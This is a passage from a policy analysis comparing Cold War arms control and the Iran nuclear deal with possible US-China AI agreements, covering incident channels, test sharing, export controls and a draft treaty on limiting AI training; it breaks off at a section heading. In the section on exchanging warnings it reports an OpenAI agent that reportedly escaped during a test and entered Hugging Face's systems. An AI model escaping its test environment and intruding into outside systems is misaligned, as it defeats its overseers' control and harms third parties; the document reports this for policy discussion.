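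It is still uncertain how many warheads Russia then destroyed, because it reported progress but never published figures that outsiders could check. American officials believe it has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads today, and have accused it of keeping some that it had promised to eliminate. The United States also interpreted its own pledge narrowly, and kept nuclear warheads for ship-launched cruise missiles in storage until it decided in 2010 to retire them.

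The 1991 initiatives probably took far more weapons out of service than the INF Treaty did, and much faster. They worked because both governments already wanted to get rid of weapons that frightened them. Washington and Beijing could use the same method for AI promises that suit them both, such as guarding dangerous models against theft. If either later suspected the other of keeping only half the promise, it would have the same trouble finding out.

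### Why AI is harder to give up than a missile

American soldiers destroyed Pershing missiles by bolting each rocket motor to a stand, burning off the fuel, then crushing and burying the casing while Soviet inspectors watched. Inspectors could also watch a company delete an AI model, but they couldn't show that no copy remained, because one would fit on a few hard drives. Chips are more like missiles because a government can count them and can't copy them like files.

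But chips, unlike missiles, have many uses. The Votkinsk factory made two missiles that looked alike, and thirty inspectors with an X-ray machine could tell them apart. An X-ray of a data centre would not show whether its work was civilian or military. Neither government is going to ban the chips, so most limits on AI would have the same weakness as the 100-warhead rule, because violations could be hidden among a great deal of legal activity. A ban on training any model above a certain size would recover part of the advantage of a total ban, because a single oversized training run would be a violation, but inspectors would still have to recognise such a run.

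The two governments also owned their missiles and could order their own soldiers to destroy them, whereas private companies own most frontier models. Soviet inspectors did watch the gates of a privately run plant in Utah, but the company that ran it built Pershing motors for one customer, the US government, which could stop buying them. An AI company has millions of other customers, so a president would probably need a new law, or the company's consent, to let Chinese inspectors in.

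Both sides also gave up less under the INF Treaty than one might expect from the 2,692 missiles it eliminated. Stephen Sestanovich, a former Reagan official, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher* that Soviet long-range missiles could still hit every target in Europe that the SS-20 had covered. Both armies had also known for years what the banned missiles could do.

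Frontier AI is more like missile defence in 1986. The United States was ahead in research that might produce a decisive advantage, and Reagan would not confine that research to the laboratory. He and Gorbachev never resolved that dispute, but they reached a treaty by leaving it out. This turned out to be fairly safe because SDI never produced the shield that Gorbachev feared. Trump and Xi could also sign an agreement that left out the race to build more capable models, but the risk would be much larger because AI research is already producing results.

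## The Iran nuclear deal and a change of president

Trump left the Iran nuclear deal even though Iran was keeping to it, according to inspectors. Five months later, he announced that the United States would also leave the missile treaty, which Russia had broken. The Iran deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, had unusually thorough inspections but almost no support from the party that took power in Washington 18 months later. It is therefore a good test of whether verification can save an agreement that lacks domestic political support on one side.

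### Three limits and how they fit together

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90.

Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The text of the deal, in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), caps the level of enrichment and the uranium stockpile, and allows Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges. A summary from Senator Manchin's office gives the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges before the deal.

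| | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | almost 20%, until early 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |

A low enrichment level offers limited reassurance because most of the work needed to reach weapons grade happens early. For every 7 atoms of uranium-235, natural uranium contains 993 others, uranium enriched to 3.67 percent contains about 184, and weapons-grade uranium contains fewer than one. By the standard formula for separation work, assuming the waste keeps 0.3 percent uranium-235, reaching 3.67 percent takes about 64 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of that work, and reaching 60 percent takes about 98 percent.

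The deal therefore also had to limit Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium and how fast Iran could process it. According to the Arms Control Association, one bomb would take roughly four times the permitted stockpile, and under the limits Iran would need about 12 months to make enough material for one. That gave other governments time to notice and respond.

### What the inspectors reported

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, reported on Iran every three months. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2018) was its last report before Trump left the deal. Iran had 109.5 kg of enriched uranium, below the cap of 202.8 kg (the amount of uranium in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas). It had not enriched uranium above 3.67 percent or installed more centrifuges than the deal allowed.

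Inspectors could enter the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day if they asked. Instruments measured the enrichment level continuously, and electronic seals showed whether anyone had opened them. The inspectors had also visited every other site they needed to see. This cost about €9.2 million a year.

Iran's record was not perfect. In 2016 it twice went slightly over its limit for heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this each time. The IAEA was also still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. Such evaluations take years and can't completely rule out a secret site. Eight days before Trump left the deal, Israel revealed documents that its spies had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents added to the evidence that Iran had lied about its past work on a bomb, but most of that work dated from before 2004, so they did not show that Iran was breaking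 the deal's limits.

### Why Obama did not submit it as a treaty

When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in July 2015 why the deal was not a treaty, he replied, "because you can't pass a treaty anymore". Groves (2015) objected in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* that expedience was no reason to avoid the Senate on something so important.

Kerry was probably right about the votes. Republicans held 54 of the 100 Senate seats, and in March 47 of them had signed a letter warning Iran's leaders that the deal could expire the day Obama left office. Kerry reacted with "utter disbelief", according to PBS's *Kerry says Congress would not be able to change terms* (2015). The United States withdrew from the deal less than 16 months after Obama left office.

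Congress had 60 days to review the deal, as The Iran Primer's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal* describes. That September, opponents in the Senate got 58 of the 60 votes they needed to bring a resolution against it to a final vote. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

Kerry also said that Congress could not change the terms because the deal would not be legally binding. Its non-binding status kept out hostile amendments but made the deal easier for the next president to abandon.

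### How Trump left

On 8 May 2018 Trump ordered federal agencies to start restoring the American sanctions. *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that he needed nobody's consent, because both administrations treated the unsigned deal as a political commitment and Congress had let the president decide whether to waive the sanctions. Obama had lifted them by issuing waivers, and Trump stopped issuing them. Foreign companies had 90 to 180 days to wind down their business with Iran or face American penalties, even if their own governments were staying in the deal.

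The UN Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution that "calls upon" states to support it. Lawyers disagreed about whether those words created a legal duty, and Trump withdrew from the deal anyway.

The deal protected the other countries against Iranian cheating much better than it protected Iran against an American exit. A government that accused Iran of a serious breach could go to the Security Council after about 35 days of talks. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. A veto normally blocks sanctions, but here it would restore them, so the United States, Britain or France could end the relief and Russia and China could not prevent it.

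If Washington broke the deal, Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying too. Iran warned in the text that it would do so if the sanctions returned. Under the same text, the American promise not to restore sanctions applied only to an administration "acting consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress".

### What Iran did next

Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year. Its stockpile was 123.9 kg in the first inspection report after Trump's announcement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA*. Iran hoped that European trade would make up for the American sanctions, but few large companies would risk losing access to the United States.

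In July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium at 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Biden tried to revive the deal, but during the talks Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and Biden couldn't give one. The talks failed partly for this reason, which makes them a clear example of the commitment problem. Biden's sincerity did not help because Iran was worried about his successor.

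Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, Britain, France and Germany used the deal's procedure to restore UN sanctions, and in October Iran declared that the deal had ended. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear sites were attacked during it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

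In November 2026 inspectors still could not return to the sites bombed in 2025. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Earlier that month Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran has something to hide, but a government that expects to be bombed again also has reason to keep inspectors from learning what survived the last attack.

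### A working deal or an unsustainable one

Supporters of the deal say Trump abandoned it while it was working. The inspection reports support this view, and so does Iran's behaviour after the sanctions returned. Its stockpile of enriched uranium grew from too little for one bomb to an amount that could supply about ten.

Critics thought the deal only postponed the danger. If everyone had kept it, the limit on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026 and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile in January 2031. Iran could have started building more advanced centrifuges for later use from the eighth year. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended.

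They also disliked that the deal did not limit Iran's support for armed groups abroad and left ballistic missiles largely to a weakly worded UN resolution. In 2016, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Report on Iran’s Compliance*, inspectors found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, while the State Department reported that Iran had increased its help to Shia militias in Iraq.

The objection to the deal's expiry dates was serious, but the US withdrawal made that problem worse. Iran exceeded the enrichment limit more than 11 years before it was due to expire. It is harder to judge whether the deal was too narrow. Negotiators might never have reached a deal that also covered missiles and militias, and Reagan and Gorbachev reached theirs by leaving out missile defence. But opponents of the Iran deal could rightly complain about what it left out, even when inspectors reported that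 Iran was complying.

Verification showed whether Iran was staying within the deal's limits, as intended, but Trump objected mainly to the limits themselves. Likewise, even perfect monitoring of Chinese and American data centres would not save an AI deal if the next president thought its terms were bad.

### Whether treaties last longer

A study of American agreements gives some evidence that Senate approval helps agreements last. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared treaties with congressional-executive agreements, which need only a simple majority in each house of Congress. The data cover 7,966 US agreements made between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list of agreements in force.

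The method comes from medicine, where researchers use it to compare how long patients survive. It can include agreements that were still in force when the data ended by counting them as having lasted at least that long. Treaties lasted longer on average, even after Nyarko accounted for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled Congress and the White House.

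Small differences in the rate at which agreements end each year can add up to large ones over decades. If 1 percent of treaties and 2 percent of the other agreements ended each year, about 74 percent of the treaties would remain after 30 years, but only about 55 percent of the other agreements. These rates are hypothetical.

The result doesn't prove that the treaty form makes a promise last, because presidents choose the form. A president might send the Senate a widely supported extradition treaty but make a controversial deal without submitting it. The extradition treaty would probably last longer even if the form had no effect. Controlling for the subject and the president can't fully remove this problem, because two agreements on the same subject may have very different support.

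Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, raises the further objection that many agreements end as planned. For example, the United States made four successive deals to supply farm goods to Taiwan. Nyarko's method would count each ending as a failure, although the cooperation continued. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with subjects where conditions were hard to predict.

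Koremenos argues that an end date can make such a promise more credible. Coffee exporters accepted quotas in 1962 partly because they could renegotiate them later, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent by 1983. AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee market, so a two-year limit that the governments had to renew might suit both better than a permanent one that was obsolete by its third year. But each renewal would also give either side a chance to demand concessions on tariffs or Taiwan.

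Nyarko's comparison doesn't cover non-binding deals such as the Iran deal and the 2026 understandings on AI, so it provides little direct evidence about them. Submitting the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty would probably not have saved it, because the Senate would have rejected it.

Senate approval doesn't stop a determined president from leaving an agreement either. Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* lists withdrawals that the first Trump administration announced, including several from treaties. One was a 1955 treaty of friendship with Iran, which the Senate had approved. Iran had used it to challenge the restored US sanctions at the International Court of Justice. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt food, medicine and some other goods, and the administration announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. Koh argues that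 Congress should take part in decisions to leave even political agreements such as the Iran deal, but Trump did not ask it to.

### Washington after January 2029

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and that day his successor could drop every understanding with Xi about AI. Congress could make some of the commitments harder to abandon, though it can't make a president talk to Beijing.

The simplest first step would be for Congress to fund an office that staffs the incident channel day and night, with engineers who can test a warning. This would cost little, and a new president would inherit a working service rather than just a statement in an old fact sheet. But Congress usually approves such spending one year at a time, so this protection would be weak.

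A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the US government would last longer, because a president can't repeal a law alone, and it would be useful even if the channel closed. Congress could also require a human decision before any nuclear launch, which would put the substance of the Lima pledge into American law without needing China's agreement.

Congress could ask to see the commitments too. A 2022 law already requires the executive to send Congress the text of important non-binding agreements. That helps less with the promise on military AI that Bessent described, since there may be no text. A review period like the one for the Iran deal would go further. It might prevent an agreement, but it would also show before signing whether anyone in the opposition party would defend it.

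Congress can also block cooperation. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and it has renewed the ban under presidents of both parties. It could attach a similar condition to funding for AI talks, or forbid sales of chips that a president had promised to Beijing. Even if Congress did neither, a new president could still tighten the chip rules, as Trump did in November 2026. China would notice the similarity to the Iran deal, in which Iran's benefits also depended on a power the next president could use differently.

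The Iran deal had been in effect for only a year when Obama left office. Boeing had agreed to sell Iran 80 aircraft, but the remaining American sanctions kept most companies out of the country, so few Americans lost anything when the deal ended. An incident channel that opened in early 2027 would have almost two years to prove useful before Trump left office. If it helped an American bank or hospital in that time, somebody in Washington would have a reason to defend it.

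### Beijing and the 2027 Party Congress

China's commitments depend heavily on Xi, but he has no fixed date for leaving office. In 2018 the national legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. His more important post, general secretary of the Communist Party, never had a term limit. The party will hold its next congress in the autumn of 2027, when Xi will be 74. He has no obvious successor and will probably stay on, in which case he would still be in power when Trump leaves office.

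The congress is more likely to replace officials below Xi. Party leaders aged 68 or over usually retire at a congress, though he has made exceptions. Vice premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent on both trade and AI, will be 72. Foreign minister Wang Yi, who agreed to a second round of AI talks in 2024, will be about 74. Both could leave their government posts by the spring of 2028. Their successors would probably keep a channel that Xi had publicly approved, but they would have to build their own relations with the Americans. They might have less than a year to do so before the US officials changed too.

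A long-serving leader doesn't always keep promises. On the day in September 2015 that Xi pledged that China would not hack for commercial gain, he also said that it did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had put missiles there, which it called defensive. Xi was still in power and had not needed a parliament's approval to keep his promise. His concentrated power would let him carry out an AI deal quickly, but it would also let him reinterpret the deal quickly, and outsiders might not see the decision.

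If Xi died or became seriously ill, it would be hard to predict whether China would keep his promises. A new leader might keep them to show continuity. But a leader who needed the army's support would find it difficult to defend limits on military AI, especially limits that China had never published.

American promises do not look very reliable from Beijing either. China helped negotiate the Iran deal, and its companies then faced American penalties for doing business that the deal allowed. Climate policy is a closer precedent, because it began with an understanding between the two presidents. In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced national emissions targets, which helped prepare the Paris Agreement. The United States left that agreement under Trump in 2020, returned under Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while China stayed in throughout.

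Chinese officials and scholars have an older complaint about Taiwan. In a 1982 communiqué, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. Reagan privately made this conditional on China keeping to a peaceful approach, and the sales continued. China regards this as a broken promise, while the United States says Chinese threats to Taiwan changed the conditions. Chinese officials also repeatedly urged Biden to act on his assurances to Xi. These complaints may exaggerate China's distrust, since they are useful to it in negotiations, but American policy did change.

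Chinese analysts therefore have good reason to look at American interests more than assurances. Cui Fan, the Beijing economist, explained Washington's position on AI in terms of its interests, as an attempt to manage the risks while keeping its lead. A Chinese negotiator who thinks like this would want any American concession delivered before January 2029. Washington prefers to deliver later, because it can't take back chips it has already delivered.

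## Proposals for limited cooperation and the case against signing

Many specialists would avoid this problem by keeping concessions out of the AI dialogue. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks should focus on reducing risks and not resemble arms control negotiations. Technical officials would meet often to share what they know about testing and safeguarding models, and neither government would owe anything in return. They suggest the Lima pledge as a possible model. They believe Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce it, because each already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons.

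In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons and use the talks to learn from the other. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now.

The table lists the main proposals, starting with the least demanding.

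| Measure | What the two sides share | What each keeps secret | Why each would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging warnings | What went wrong, what it has reached and how to stop it | How the model works, and intelligence about hostile governments | A quick explanation makes retaliation less likely |
| Comparing tests | How to organise a test and judge the result | Dangerous questions and answers, and tricks for getting past safeguards | Better tests make its own models safer |
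| Keeping models from terrorists and criminals | Signs of misuse and ways to block it | Intelligence sources, and software flaws nobody has fixed | The same attackers could hit either country |
| Similar domestic rules | The rules and how well they work | Companies' designs and military test results | It needs protection from its own companies' mistakes |

### Exchanging warnings

The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September without defining an incident. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggest a definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would reserve the channel for sudden events that require an urgent, large-scale response because an AI system is endangering life or property. This would exclude models that slowly become less reliable and attacks clearly carried out by a hostile government.

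Excluding hostile attacks is sensible but hard to do in practice, because a government whose ports have stopped working needs the channel most while it is unsure whether anyone attacked it. The rule should probably stop officials from using the channel to argue about blame, but let them ask what is happening.

Elmgren and Koh also want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that the staff know the line works. The existing defence telephone link is a poor substitute because calls require 48 hours' notice. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add a standing body to agree on definitions and review each incident afterwards. They model it partly on the annual maritime safety talks, though Beijing cancelled those talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

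Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University would start smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) points to an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. China also has reasons of its own to want early warnings. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh.

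### Comparing tests for dangerous capabilities

Red teams attack a model to find its weaknesses and learn how people could misuse it. A team might ask the model for help making a pathogen, then have biologists judge whether its answers would be useful to a novice. Singer wants the two governments to discuss how to organise such teams, but not to share the specialist biology that developers feed into some models or ways of tricking a model into revealing sensitive data.

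One objection is that sharing a test may reveal how to build the capability it measures. Sheehan accepts that the two can be hard to separate. The problem is probably worst for hacking. If software can check whether a model has broken into a computer, a developer can use the test to train the model by letting it try thousands of times and reinforcing whatever works. A biology test that human experts have to mark is less useful for training, although its questions may still point to dangerous knowledge.

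Officials can reduce this risk by discussing how a test is designed without sharing its questions. They could explain how many attempts they give a model, whether they switch off its safeguards first, and what result would delay its release. Sheehan suggests that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would still have to argue about individual cases. If they judged the details too risky to share, Sheehan would have them discuss broader approaches instead.

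The United States could gain from exchanging AI safety research with China even if China shared less. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, recommends that both countries publish their research on controlling AI. The centre thinks American publication might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the research in models that anyone can download.

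Sheehan also expects the talks to show how well each side understands the dangers. An official can easily claim to take a risk "very seriously", but it is much harder to bluff through a detailed technical discussion. Doing well in such a discussion is evidence only of competence, because a team that knew how to test a model could still skip the test to meet a deadline.

### Keeping models from terrorists and criminals

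In May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Researchers at Fudan University observed that this shifted attention from the two governments' own conduct to a threat they share.

A small poll suggests this is a good place to start. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, asked 13 specialists to rate 12 possible topics for their value and for the chance of progress. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial talks. Four topics scored well on both measures together: AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

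The former officials, the only participants who had negotiated with Beijing, were much gloomier about progress than the others. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel found the participants mostly through professional contacts, so the poll is a rough guide to how negotiators think, not a forecast.

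Xiao also proposes that the two governments identify infrastructure that deserves special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Criminals wouldn't obey these lists. If the lists covered the governments' own hackers, following them would require more of Washington and Beijing than any other measure against terrorists, and this measure would probably be the first to fail.

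China's free-to-download models are a larger gap, because their developers can't recall them or control how people modify them. Protecting a model from theft also serves no purpose if its developer gives it away. MacCarthy and Schonander would still not press China to restrict open models. They expect Beijing to see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington encourages open models too. They prefer joint work on making these models harder to misuse, which they call an unsolved technical problem.

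Until somebody solves this problem, the main safeguards have to come before release. A developer could test the model, leave dangerous biology out of its training data, or give defenders a few weeks to repair their software. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts heard a hint of future restrictions on open models in a July speech in which Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI.

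### Similar rules without a joint promise

Both countries already have some of the rules that a parallel approach would need. China requires companies to register and test models. Its early rules mainly controlled what AI could spread online. Regulators later added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and they are now developing safeguards for AI agents. Sheehan argues that none of this dramatically slowed Chinese innovation. But because much of the system began as information control, official approval of a Chinese model may reveal little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

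American practice changed quickly in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to manage model risks with the government. Ten days later, the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use until the government lifted the restriction on it, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American users. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

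The Center for American Progress called this in effect a secret licensing system, because the administration had not published the framework. In September the framework still exempted Chinese open models, so American companies faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese companies did. Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions for discussing AI rules. Washington should separate genuine security threats from ordinary competition and prove that any rules apply equally to American companies, for example through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. That assessment seems generous, since the framework was secret and the audits were planned in only one state and were more than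 a year away.

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found overlap, at least on paper, in how the two countries describe AI risks and propose to govern them. The two countries could cooperate without adopting the same rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that cooperation on civil aviation and nuclear safety began with narrow, practical measures that grew into larger systems.

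### Why self-interest needs little enforcement

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would save the country that takes it $1.5 billion a year in expected damage. Because AI accidents cross borders, it would save the other country the same amount. Each government gains by taking the precaution, whatever the other does. Neither has a reason to cheat, so they don't need to check on each other.

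If the precaution costs $2 billion, a government that acts alone loses $0.5 billion. If both act, each spends $2 billion and saves $3 billion, for a gain of $1 billion. But each would gain more by letting the other pay, so they would need a joint promise and some way to verify it. Measures that rely on self-interest leave out every such precaution, probably including training the next model more slowly.

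Talks without promises can still make a few more precautions worthwhile. If sharing test methods cut the cost from $2 billion to $1.4 billion, each government would take the precaution alone. Convincing evidence of a danger could have the same effect by raising a government's estimate of the damage at home. Racing makes precautions less worthwhile, because a month's delay is a bigger setback when a rival is close behind. Sheehan hopes that learning about each other's safeguards will slightly ease the fear of falling behind, but accepts that the parallel approach "might well prove insufficient".

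### What Chinese experts and officials want

Chinese specialists mostly ask for narrow cooperation too. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026). The newsletter also summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports exchanges on incidents and testing but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. She also wants Global South countries to take part, though the American proposals give them little attention.

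In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposes building on the Lima pledge by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He also wants experts to go through nuclear command systems step by step and agree on where AI must not be used, since he considers a complete ban unrealistic. This would fill part of the gap the pledge left, but both governments would have to discuss systems they normally keep secret.

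These scholars don't speak for the Chinese government, which has said less about what it wants. Xiao complains that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and has let Americans propose most of the topics. There is some sign that Chinese interest in the largest risks is real. Three American researchers visited China shortly before the May summit to discuss loss of control over AI, and *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that they found a basis for structured talks.

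The main disagreement is about chips. Sheehan, Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, partly because of what happened in Geneva. The Fudan researchers call chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity, which supports the American worry that Beijing will use safety talks to win concessions. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can use a channel as leverage if both think they need it, and Sheehan would leave the talks if Beijing wanted to discuss only chips.

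The September agreement on the channel supports the reply, but the pressure may now take a different form. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If Washington agreed to that, scheduling talks would give Beijing some influence over the timing of export controls.

### Who should lead the talks

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to Bessent's leading role. It argues that the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety" and worries that finance officials will negotiate commitments because they look good at a summit. China has also made the talks part of its trade negotiations. On 24 September its commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations in the United States and would continue follow-up work there, according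 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Part of the reason is that David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March and trade officials on both sides were already discussing AI, as the Fudan researchers note. Bessent also has regular access to Trump, which a technical office would lack.

MacCarthy and Schonander would pair senior officials with government experts. For the incident channel, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests models with American companies. China's foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, which already assesses Chinese models. This would closely involve people who understand the models, but it would also bring back the Chinese diplomats who led the delegation in Geneva, so the regulator's experts would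 need a substantial role.

Kimmel advises officials to ask companies, scientists and safety groups what they need before writing an agenda. The US government did this for the new Board of Trade by inviting public comments on tariffs. Kimmel would start with working groups on one or two subjects and keep export controls in the existing trade talks. With Bessent and He Lifeng running both sets of talks, keeping them separate would depend mostly on the two men's discipline.

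### The case against signing

R Street supports the talks but thinks Washington should sign nothing, and it cites two past arms agreements as warnings. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the interwar limits on battleships, after its rivals had planned their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

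The Soviet case is more worrying for AI because the ban on biological weapons had no inspections to reveal cheating, whereas Japan withdrew openly. R Street argues that AI has nothing like a ship's tonnage to count and that a laboratory obeying a treaty would look the same as one breaking it. Compute can be counted, which partly answers the first point, but officials would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

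Neither example is a reason to avoid warnings or talks about testing, because these don't stop a country from building anything. R Street agrees, and even supports working towards a consensus on military AI, but it fears that talks will gradually turn into limits. The White House shares this concern. After the September summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). MacCarthy and Schonander are more open to talks leading to limits, and think the two sides might eventually agree on red lines once they trust each other a little more.

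A weak promise, such as the unexplained one on military AI, can also create false confidence. Kimmel warns that the two sides may mean different things by the same words. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreigners.

The harm from a broken promise depends on whether anybody relies on it. If Washington spent less on detecting new diseases because China had promised to test its models, and China broke that promise, many people could die. A warning about an escaped agent is safer in this respect, because it prompts the other side to do more. But officials could also be misled if they took silence on the channel to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

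### More pressure or a larger deal

McGuire also supports narrow talks but expects little from them as long as China believes it can catch up. He would therefore tighten export controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing might then be worried enough to accept constraints on its AI in return for even modest limits on American AI. He expects China to keep its word because better American models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate.

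A larger lead would improve Washington's bargaining position but also give it less reason to limit itself. Beijing would then be relying on a promise from a rival that was pulling further ahead, which is close to the situation in which Fearon expects promises to fail. McGuire also doesn't explain how a better model would let Washington see what is happening inside a Chinese data centre.

Bessent argued on 8 September that "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. The Center for American Progress wanted him to ask the Chinese now whether they would slow down, and to agree with them on what kind of threat would justify it. The two governments soon agreed on two of the center's other proposals, a channel for urgent warnings and a date for further talks, but published no definition of such a threat.

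In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue for a larger deal alongside continued competition. They think export controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, because China has the engineers and will eventually get the computing power. They also warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war. This is a serious risk for McGuire's plan because the plan depends on making Beijing afraid.

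Their alternative is to reassure Beijing that Washington does not want to destabilise the Chinese government, then negotiate commitments that each side can verify, probably by tracking compute. They cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They hoped Trump's liking for deals would make an agreement easier. Trump has since made several deals with Xi, but none limits what an American company may build.

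## A draft treaty to limit AI training and how it would be checked

A limit on what companies may build would need much closer checking than anything Trump and Xi have agreed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a limit in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if developers build it with anything like current methods. Their agreement would stop anyone from training more capable general-purpose models, potentially for decades, until researchers knew how to control superintelligence. They accept that neither Washington nor Beijing wants this yet. The draft is still useful for judging milder limits, because inspectors would face many of the same problems checking them.

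### What the agreement would ban

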